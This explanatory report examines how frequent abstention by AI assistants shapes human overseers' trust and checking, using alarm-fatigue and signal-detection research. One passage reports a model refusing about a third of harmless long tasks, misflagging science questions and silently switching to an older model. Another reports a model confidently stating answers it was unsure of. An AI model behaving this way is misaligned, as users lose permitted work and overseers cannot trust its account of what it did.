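# How human reliance changes when AI assistants frequently decline to answer

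## What it means to decline an answer and to rely on an assistant

An overseer is a person who accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces. Suppose an overseer has to approve an AI-written research report that makes 1,000 factual claims. A second AI system, the assistant, compares each claim with its sources and returns a verdict of supported or not supported. For some claims, it instead states that it cannot tell. The overseer has to settle those claims alone and decide how closely to check the verdicts the assistant did return.

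An assistant declines to answer, which researchers call abstention, when it estimates that its answer is too likely to be wrong or unhelpful. Developers want this behaviour because language models, the systems behind most current assistants, sometimes produce fluent false answers, known as hallucinations. An assistant that withholds the answers it would probably get wrong passes on fewer errors. But its users don't necessarily make fewer errors, because they adapt. They may make worse decisions on the declined cases than they would have without any AI, check the remaining answers less, or stop using the assistant.

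### Abstention and its neighbours

Researchers do not agree on what to call the different ways a model declines to answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish "epistemic abstention", where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, from "safety refusal", where it declines a harmful or disallowed request that it may be able to fulfil. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, use "refusal" for cases where the model does not know the answer. "Policy refusal" is broader than "safety refusal" and covers every case in which a safety, legal or business rule forbids the answer, regardless of what the assistant knows.

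Abstention and policy refusal are hard to distinguish when a rule against answering exists because the answers are unreliable. A hospital might forbid its assistant to recommend drug doses because it gets too many of them wrong. A useful test is whether the assistant would still decline if it were certain of the answer. If so, the response is a policy refusal, as it is for the hospital's assistant. The user often can't apply this test, since a bare "I am unable to answer that question" could be either.

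An assistant may decline to answer for many reasons. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six covered by AbstentionBench, a collection of test questions that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. A question may leave out a necessary fact, have an answer that nobody knows yet, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, allow several readings, or concern something that has changed since the model's training. In all six cases, the problem lies in the question or its timing. An assistant may also decline a sound question because it doesn't know the answer, which is the more common situation for an overseer checking claims.

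A hedged answer is an answer with a warning attached, such as "probably supported, but the source is ambiguous". Lim and colleagues found that some of their models' responses were hard to classify because they rejected a question's premise and then stated a concrete value anyway. A single choice between "answered" and "abstained" undercounted these responses, so the team separately recorded whether each response expressed abstention and whether it attempted an answer. Whether it attempted an answer matters more for the study of reliance. The reader can act on a stated value even if the response also rejects the premise, so such a response works as a hedged answer.

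A request for approval is different because the assistant lacks permission. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often have to stop for this reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results that accompanies the models' release, includes a check for agents that act without the required human approval. An agent paying invoices might instead find two suppliers with the same name and ask which one to pay. It has then abstained on one question and asked for the missing fact. This resembles a request for approval, but answering "go ahead" would not tell the agent which supplier to pay.

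In a technical failure, such as a dropped connection or a crash, the assistant makes no judgement about the answer. An outage in the database of sources is less clear-cut, because the assistant may find nothing and report that it cannot tell whether a claim has support. This is a reasonable abstention, but an overseer who takes it as a hint that the claim is doubtful misreads it, because the assistant would have given the same message for every claim in the report.

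### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is what a person believes about how good the assistant is, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaire ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the assistant's output, and researchers measure it by behaviour, such as accepting an answer. The two can differ. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An overseer with 1,000 claims and a deadline may think poorly of the assistant and still accept its verdicts without checking them.

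In the standard experiment on reliance on advice, a person acts as judge and an AI as adviser. The participant usually decides alone first, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. Experimenters can count how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. They also sort cases by whether the advice was right, because a high rate of switching isn't good or bad in itself. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

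Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured reliance with this kind of sorting. Twenty used a design with several steps, and 20 also collected subjective measures. Raees and Papangelis argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, which is a reason to be careful when applying the results to professional overseers.

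Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not signal one. An overseer shows it by passing a false claim that the assistant marked "supported", or by overlooking a mislabelled chart that the assistant did not flag. People miss some problems under any conditions, so an experimenter needs a comparison group that works without AI, and counts only the misses beyond that group's as automation bias.

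Disuse means ignoring or abandoning an aid that would have helped. The term comes from a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who contrasted it with misuse, or relying on an aid too much. Experimenters can see disuse in single decisions, when people reject correct advice, or over a longer period, when people stop opening the tool.

Measures based on advice do not apply directly to declined items, because there is no advice to accept or reject. To find out how declining affects people's final decisions on these items, researchers have to compare the accuracy of those decisions with unaided accuracy, which is how often people are right on the same items when no AI is involved.

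### What a confidence threshold does

In the simplest design, the assistant assigns each possible answer a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It gives the answer only if the score reaches a set level, the abstention threshold. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and the share it declines is its abstention rate.

A developer can also train the threshold into the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model whose prompt includes one sentence that encodes the reward for declining, at values from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average score for answering equals the chance of being right, so a model that maximises its score should decline whenever that chance is below the reward for declining. The model is therefore more cautious at a reward of 0.8 than at 0.2.

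In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims from an overseer, the assistant would get 100 wrong if it always answered. With its threshold in place, it declines 200 claims, including 60 of the 100 it would have gotten wrong.

| | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Declined (verdict withheld) | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

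Coverage has fallen from 100% to 80%, and the error rate among the answers has fallen from 10% to 5%. The threshold also causes 140 needless declines, cases where the withheld answer would have been right. These make up 70% of all declines, but the threshold is still useful because a withheld answer is six times as likely to be wrong as a given one (30% against 5%).

The tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carried no information, 200 declines would remove about 20 errors, and the error rate among the other 800 answers would stay at 10%. If the scores were perfect, 100 declines would remove all 100 errors. Real scores lie somewhere between. The model's wording also has to match its confidence, because no threshold helps a user if the reply leaves out the model's uncertainty.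 In tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

The overseer's concern is the final decisions, on which one identity always holds:

team accuracy = coverage × accuracy of final decisions on answered items + abstention rate × accuracy of final decisions on declined items

If the overseer accepts every verdict the assistant gives and is right on 80% of the declined claims, team accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. It would have been 90% if the assistant had always answered and the overseer had always agreed. The gain depends on the overseer's accuracy on the 200 declined claims. The assistant would have been right on 140 of them (70%), so declining lowers team accuracy if the overseer gets fewer than 140 right.

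Few overseers accept every verdict, and the rate at which they agree with the assistant doesn't show whether their disagreements improve accuracy. Suppose the overseer accepts 30 of the 40 wrong verdicts and overrules 38 of the 760 right ones. The overseer has then agreed with the assistant on 94% of the answered claims and caught a quarter of its errors. But accuracy on those claims is 91.5%, lower than the 95% that accepting every verdict would have given, because the overseer overruled 38 right verdicts and only 10 wrong ones.

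The usual calculation treats both accuracies in the identity as fixed. It assumes that people decide the declined claims as well as they would have unaided, and that they treat the answered claims just as they would if the assistant never declined. Experiments can test these assumptions about human behaviour. At 80% coverage, a failure would do the most harm on the answered claims, where each percentage point of lost accuracy means eight fewer correct decisions in the batch, compared with two on the declined claims. If an overseer used to catch half of the 40 remaining errors but stops checking because the assistant seems so careful, the batch has 20 fewer correct decisions. Accuracy on the declined claims would have to drop by ten percentage points to do the same damage.

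### How often assistants decline in 2026

The most widely reported figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to penalise wrong guesses. A model answers factual questions from memory, and its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means even the best gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

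Models have improved greatly since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting gets 79% of questions right with a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it fails to get right, compared with only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Since Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is at most 77%, it must decline or only partly answer at least 22% of all questions.

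A model that knows more can make fewer errors without declining more often. In the September listing from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right on the earlier version of the benchmark, with a net score of 43. That implies about 24% wrong and the same 9% declined or partly answered. The two question sets differ, but the later one is harder because the company had removed questions that most models could answer. Developers also change how often their models decline from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines these questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for nearly the same net score.

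The scoring rule gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a decline, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above a threshold of 50%. An overseer approving claims in a medical report would want a far more cautious assistant than one tuned to this score.

Policy refusals need a separate count, which depends on the part of the product being tested. When Anthropic tested its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none when developers reached it directly and 0.34% on the consumer site claude.ai, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%. Those tests left out the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block an answer or hand the task to a weaker model. Refusal rates can be much higher with such safeguards on. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark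 Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to an older model partway through, with a note in a separate log rather than in the response. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

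Counting abstentions is easier than telling needless ones from warranted ones, because the withheld answer is invisible. As a proxy, most benchmarks use whether the question had an answer at all. AbstentionBench mixes answerable and unanswerable questions so that a model can't score well by declining everything. Some of what looks like good judgement about the limits of knowledge is a general readiness to decline. In one task on the HalluLens benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted. Nahar and colleagues note that it also declined 56.77% of the questions that could be answered. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, found that models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

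In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain more when the right answer is missing. They gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with "I abstain from answering" among the options, in one version that included the right answer and another that replaced it with a wrong one. With the right answer available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for its ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and for six of the eight models the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Fable 5.1, which declined or part-answered about 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, abstained on 36% of these when the right answer was available. Abstention rates depend on the test as well as the model, and neither figure is a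 good estimate of how often a user would see the model decline in everyday work.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer was among the options. This includes more than needless declines, because a model that abstained might otherwise have picked a wrong option. In their results, when the right answer was available, Astra answered 37 questions in every 100 and got about 34 of them right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained, got about 58 in 100 right. As a rough estimate, if Astra could have matched that by always answering, about 24 of its 63 abstentions withheld a right answer and the other 39 spared the user a wrong one. To measure this directly, a tester would have to ask Astra the declined questions again without the option to abstain.

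## A declined answer as a warning signal: lessons from alarm experiments

In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, the assistant declined 200 and could have answered 140 of them correctly. An overseer who sees that many needless declines may take the next one less seriously, or begin to doubt the 800 verdicts the assistant did give. Psychologists have studied much the same problem with alarms. An alarm also has a threshold, and its users also have to decide how much to trust a warning and how much to trust the absence of one.

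### The four outcomes of an alarm

When a fault is present, an alarm that sounds is a hit and one that stays silent is a miss. When there is no fault, an alarm that sounds is a false alarm and one that stays silent is a correct silence (a "correct rejection" in textbooks). The table shows an invented example with 1,000 cases, 50 of which have a fault.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
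| Alarm | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct silences | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This alarm catches 90% of the faults and sounds in 10% of the healthy cases. But the operator doesn't know which cases are healthy, so they need two other figures. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 45 of 140, or 32%. The negative predictive value is the share of silences when there is no fault, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

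Most of the alarms are false even though the detector is fairly good, because healthy cases outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If half of the 1,000 cases had a fault, the same detector would have positive and negative predictive values of 90%. Most laboratory experiments on this subject use an even mix, so their participants see a higher share of true alarms than people who watch for rare events.

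Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, separates how good a detector is from how readily it sounds. It measures quality with d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A detector that performs at chance has a d′ of zero, and the alarm in the table has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′. Lowering it makes the alarm sound more often, so there are fewer misses and more false alarms.

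### Two ways of trusting an alarm

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning when it sounds, and the other response is acting as if all is well when no warning sounds. Alarm researchers call the second response "reliance", but "trusting silence" is clearer, because "reliance" can also mean acting on a machine's output in general. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and trusts silence by not worrying about ice the rest of the time.

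Meyer argued that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and trusting silence only on the negative one. A cost calculation shows why. Let p be the chance of a fault, given what the alarm is doing now. Acting is worthwhile when

p × loss from an ignored fault > (1 − p) × cost of acting for nothing.

If an ignored fault does ten times as much harm as a needless shutdown, the operator should act whenever p, the probability of a fault, is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the invented example, p is 32% after an alarm, so the operator should act even though most alarms are false. During silence p is 0.6%, so silence is correct 99.4% of the time and the operator should carry on with other work. Each decision depends only on the probability of a fault in that situation, so the reliability of silence should not affect the response to an alarm, or vice versa.

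People did not follow this logic closely even in the experiment that first suggested the distinction. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a simulated production task with a warning light. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

Both responses are behaviours, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that neither term implies a particular psychological cause. The simplest measure is the share of cues that people follow. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, for instance, compliance is the share of the aid's target indications after which the screener reported a target. The weakness of this measure is that a screener who ignores the aid completely will still agree with it whenever both are right. A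 better measure compares people's decisions after a cue with their own decisions without an aid.

### Experiments with false alarms and misses

If Meyer is right, experiments should show that false alarms make people slow to respond to alarms but don't make them watch the gauges during silence. They should also show that misses make people watch the gauges during silence without slowing their response to alarms.

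In a test Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. More misses by the alert affected only how much pilots trusted its silence, as Meyer's account predicts, but more false alarms seemed to affect both that trust and how pilots responded when the alert sounded. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) call that evidence statistically weak.

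*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to study the same task more directly. Each of the 39 student pilots had a perfect alert, an alert prone to false alarms, an alert prone to misses, or no alert. False alarms reduced compliance with the alert, but misses did not. When the pilots were busy, they took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges after a perfect alert, 4.0 seconds after a miss-prone one, and 16 seconds after one prone to false alarms. Pilots without an alert took 19 seconds to notice a failure.

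During quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone alert spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 5.7% for those with the perfect alert. Meyer's account predicts this too. It doesn't predict that pilots with the alert prone to false alarms, which signaled nearly every failure, would still spend 11.3% of their time on the gauges, about as much as pilots with no alert (13.0%). But each pilot faced only ten failures, and each unreliable alert made only four errors.

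Dixon and colleagues then ran a test with many more errors. Thirty-two students, eight to a group, used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in the centre of a box while working out, by mental arithmetic, whether a gauge had left its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials, half with a fault. One unreliable aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

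| Aid | True alarms | Safe silences | Time to respond to a fault that set off the alarm | Overall detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms made responses four times slower and also worsened performance on the joystick task before any alarm had sounded. During that time, the average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the two unreliable aids was too small to distinguish from chance, but the false-alarm-prone aid was clearly worse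 than the perfect one. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a fault, so its users had no reason to look away from the ball to check for faults while it was silent.

The students' decisions followed a different pattern from their tracking. They agreed with 92% of the false-alarm-prone aid's correct silences, almost the same as with the perfect aid (93%), but with 82% of the miss-prone aid's. False alarms apparently changed how much attention people gave to the gauge more than what they concluded from silence.

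Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the tracking. False alarms may be so conspicuous that people come to see the whole aid as faulty, without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. This would have been sensible, because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. The researchers see the slow responses as evidence against this third explanation, since preparation should have made people faster.

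An experiment with visible cues removed some of these possibilities. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images. Students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before each image and received feedback after each decision. Together, the cues and feedback made false alarms no more conspicuous than misses.

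When red cues were right 90% of the time, students followed them equally well whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues only 75%, the green cues had no measurable influence on students' decisions. Green cues did influence decisions when red cues were right 95% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that an aid's false alarms can make people disregard its all-clears, although each group had only about 15 people.

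Fear of missing something may explain the asymmetry. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students re-check images for a small penalty, in a task presented as either cancer screening or sorting two types of tissue. When the aid was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version often re-checked both "target" and "no target" cues. This pattern disappeared in the tissue version, where students re-checked far less. Students whose aid was equally accurate on both cues re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, suggesting that people more readily doubt an all-clear than a warning. However, the framing had little effect with the other aids, which the researchers had not expected.

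Other experiments found no such asymmetry. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation…*, tried to replicate it in simulated baggage screening. People responded faster to targets with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but neither kind of error generally did more harm to response times or accuracy.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), even found that a shift towards false alarms helped. Two groups of 12 student pilots steered while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. One group's alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and the other's made four times as many false alarms as misses. Pilots with the second alert responded more slowly in some conditions, but their detection score rose from 1.89 to 3.38 and their steering error fell by about a tenth.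 In the basic version of the alerts, the share of alarms that were true fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were safe rose from 71% to 82%. On Meyer's account, pilots should then comply with alarms slightly less and trust silence more, which fits the slower responses and better steering. The large gain in detection is harder to explain, as Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge.

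The effort of checking also matters. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students one of four alarms with the same sensitivity (d′) but different thresholds, from 67% hits and 3% false alarms to 91% hits and 15% false alarms. The students were steering a simulated mining drill, and a tone told them when to switch windows to look at a cart. They responded to about 97% of the tones whichever alarm they had, and the alarm made no difference to how often they looked without a tone. Switching windows took almost no effort, so they had little reason to be selective. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, by contrast, drivers ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability once false alarms were among the errors.

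The evidence on misses is more consistent. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 52 students alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of engine faults and never went off without a fault, while 13 others worked without an alarm. Over half an hour, the students whose alarm missed the most faults came to watch the gauges as much as those with no alarm, but only while the alarm was silent. When it sounded, all the groups gave the gauges similar attention.

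Misses reliably make people less likely to trust that no alarm means no problem, but usually don't affect how they respond to alarms. False alarms often make people less likely to respond to alarms, and sometimes also reduce their trust in silence. The size of this last effect varies with the task, and most of the evidence for it comes from small groups of students.

### Applying the results to declined answers

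A decline can serve as an alarm in which the "fault" is an error by the assistant. Declining is a warning that the withheld answer would be wrong, and answering is the all-clear. The 1,000 claims in the batch fall into the same four outcomes as the cases in the invented alarm example.

| | Alarm example | Assistant's batch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 45 faults caught | 60 wrong answers withheld |
| Misses | 5 faults without an alarm | 40 wrong answers given |
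| False alarms | 95 | 140 needless declines |
| Correct silences | 855 | 760 right answers given |
| Warnings that are true | 32% | 30% |
| All-clears that are right | 99.4% | 95% |

The assistant detects its own errors with a d′ of about 1.27, half that of the invented alarm. An overseer complies with a decline by treating the claim as one where the assistant's answer would be unsafe and examining it carefully, and trusts silence, the absence of a decline, by accepting the assistant's verdict without checking it. If overseers react to needless declines as Dixon's students reacted to false alarms, they will take declines less seriously and also check verdicts more than the verdicts' accuracy warrants.

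This prediction and Meyer's are opposite when the developer makes the assistant more cautious. Suppose it now declines 300 claims, including 75 of the 100 it would get wrong. Needless declines rise from 140 to 225, and the share of declines that are true warnings falls from 30% to 25%. The remaining 700 verdicts are 96.4% right, up from 95%. By Meyer's logic, the overseer should trust each verdict slightly more. If false alarms make people trust all-clears less, the overseer will trust the verdicts less even though they are more accurate.

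The comparison applies only to declines caused by the confidence threshold, since a policy refusal or a database outage gives no warning about the answer's accuracy. An answer also gives the overseer a verdict to compare with the source, which a silent alarm does not. The experiments with green and red cues are therefore a closer model than those with an auditory alarm. One explanation that Dixon and colleagues considered, disruption from frequent sounds, has no obvious counterpart in a list of claims.

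#### Needless declines are hard to see

In alarm systems, false alarms tend to be easy to notice and misses hard to notice, since an operator who responds to a false alarm looks at the gauge and finds nothing wrong. An assistant's needless declines are harder to discover than its wrong verdicts. An overseer who checks a wrong verdict can see that it conflicts with the source, but one who settles a declined claim learns at most whether the claim has support, not whether the assistant would have reached the same verdict. The overseer therefore can't tell the 140 needless declines from the 60 warranted ones.

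People's reactions depend on what they can observe. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias…*, had 70 people search sonar images for naval mines with an aid, without feedback during the main trials. Doubling the rate of false alarms, from 12% to 24% of the images without a mine, made no difference to how much people said they trusted the aid in questionnaires, although the aid also missed fewer mines at the higher rate. Telling people the error rates in advance raised their stated trust. People who didn't know the rates reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, even though their stated trust did not change.

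Feedback can also make people use a good aid more. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students in a simulated quality-control task an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. Feedback made students more likely both to comply with the aid and to trust its silence. With the better aid, it also raised the combined d′ of student and aid from 2.0 to 2.5, while the aid alone would have reached 2.6. Without feedback, students who had the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. People who get no feedback may therefore fail to notice needless declines and also be too reluctant to use good verdicts.

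The students in Onnasch and colleagues' study adapted to their alarms without feedback, but they could see the missed faults on the gauges in front of them. The nearest equivalent for an overseer is a decline on an obviously easy claim, such as one copied word for word from its source. Wickens and Colcombe note earlier evidence that people's dependence on an aid varies with how obvious its errors are. If that applies here, a few declines on easy claims could do more damage than many needless declines on hard ones.

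#### A decline takes information away

An operator can read the gauge whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm adds information. When an assistant declines to answer, the overseer still has the claim and its source, and learns that the assistant was unsure, but loses a verdict that would have been right 70% of the time.

A decline also doesn't indicate which decision to make. People who hear a fire alarm know to leave the building, but an overseer can't learn from "I cannot tell" whether to approve or reject the claim. Someone who rejects a claim because the assistant declined has mistaken doubt about the assistant's answer for evidence against the claim. Alarm researchers count how often people do what the cue indicates, but that method won't measure compliance with a decline. An experimenter would have to measure how much care people take, for example by recording how long they spend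 with the source.

#### The work remains

Much of the harm from false alarms comes from people ignoring the next alarm or responding to it late. In Wickens and colleagues' drone study, busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert detected 42% of system failures, compared with 92% for busy pilots who had no alert. An overseer who must rule on all 1,000 claims can't ignore a decline, because the claim stays open until someone settles it. The overseer is more like Zuniga's students, who answered nearly every tone regardless of its track record, although settling a claim takes much more effort than switching windows.

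The quality of an overseer's decisions can suffer. An overseer who has settled 50 declined claims and found nearly all of them supported may approve the next one after a glance. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, but it depends on how many declined claims turn out to be supported, not on how many declines were needless. A decline can be needless even when the claim is false, if the assistant withheld a correct "not supported" verdict. Alarm fatigue, the wearing effect of sheer numbers, could lead to the same careless approval. Unlike an overseer, ordinary users can drop the question, so the comparison with an ignored alarm fits them better.

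Meyer's arithmetic still holds despite these differences. The chance that a verdict is wrong is 5% in the batch, however many of the declines were needless, and the overseer should use that figure to decide how closely to check verdicts. The prediction that needless declines will make people doubt good verdicts is much less certain. In the alarm experiments that support it, people could mostly see which alarms were false, and in one of them the effect appeared only when a miss seemed dangerous. An overseer of a medical report may well fear a miss, but will seldom know that a decline was needless.

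More checking would take time on the 760 right verdicts, but it would also give the overseer a chance to catch the 40 wrong ones. In a direct test, researchers would give two groups verdicts that are 95% right, with the assistant declining plainly easy claims for one group and only hard claims for the other. They would then count how often people in each group open the sources behind the verdicts they receive.

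## Alarm fatigue and whether declined answers produce it

Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that can set in when people receive too many alarms. If a declined answer works as a warning, an assistant that declines 200 of every 1,000 claims might make its overseer less responsive in the same way. How likely this is depends on what causes alarm fatigue, and researchers don't even agree on what alarm fatigue is.

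Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no common definition of alarm fatigue. Many described it loosely or did not define it at all. They proposed a working definition in which repeated exposure to alarms that are frequent or require no action leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness, so that staff respond late or inadequately. Under this definition, a ward can have alarm fatigue because it has too many alarms or because most of them require no action, and the usual measurements can't distinguish between these causes. Of the 27 measurement methods they counted, 16 were questionnaires, and only two studies used laboratory experiments.

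### Three mechanisms under one name

At least three mechanisms could make people stop responding to alarms. In the cry-wolf effect, people learn from experience that most alarms are false, so they respond to fewer of them or respond more slowly. In overload, alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them, so some go unanswered even if people believe them all. In habituation, the response to any repeated stimulus weakens, regardless of what people believe or how busy they are. The response recovers after a break or when the stimulus changes.

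If a hospital switched off half of its alarms at random, the remaining alarms would be less frequent but just as likely to be false. The mechanisms predict different results in this case.

| | Half as many alarms, same share true | Same number of alarms, larger share true | Same alarms with a new sound or look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | No change | More responses | No lasting change |
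| Overload | More responses | Little change | Little change |
| Habituation | Some recovery | No change | Recovery, until the new signal becomes familiar |

Hospitals rarely test the cry-wolf effect separately from overload, because the usual remedies remove false alarms first. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) reports that several studies cut false alarms by 25% to 67% by briefly delaying each alarm before notifying staff. The delay lowers the number of alarms and raises the share that are true. If staff then respond better, either less overload or a weaker cry-wolf effect could explain it.

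Changing an assistant's abstention threshold has the same problem. The more cautious assistant in the earlier example declined more claims, and a smaller share of its declines were true warnings. If the overseer became careless, either difference, or both, could have caused it.

### Learned distrust of false alarms

The best evidence for the cry-wolf effect comes from laboratory experiments. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. In *System Operator Response to Warnings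 of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people also responded more slowly to warnings when fewer of them were true.

Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Take 100 alarms, 25 of them true. An operator who answers 25 at random will find about 6 faults, ignore 19 others and make 19 wasted trips. If ignoring a fault is as bad as making ten wasted trips, the total harm equals about 206 wasted trips. Answering every alarm would bring it to 75, and answering none would bring it to 250. The total changes in a straight line with the share of alarms answered, so the best choice is always to answer all of them or none.

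Intensive-care units have the conditions for a strong cry-wolf effect. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or had no clinical importance. In one study they describe, the staff of a children's unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days. 1,481 were false, staff set off 576 by handling the patient or the equipment, and only 119 led to a change in treatment. Designers accept so many needless alarms because they fear missing an emergency more than raising a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the "fail-safe approach", in which the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation from normal.

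Nurses seem to adapt much as the students did. Fernandes and colleagues report a finding that nurses match their response rate to the share of alarms they believe are true, so they respond about 10% of the time to a system they consider 10% reliable. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies. In one of them, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also links unanswered alarms to patients' deaths. But the wards with the most false alarms also tend to have the most alarms overall. One intensive-care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital averaged 771 alerts per bed per day, or about one every two minutes. A nurse who ignores some of them may distrust them or may be busy with another patient.

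The laboratory effect is also limited, because people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether an alarm is true, although this depends on how much other work they have. This matters for overseers, since one with the source documents at hand can check every declined claim.

### Too many signals at once

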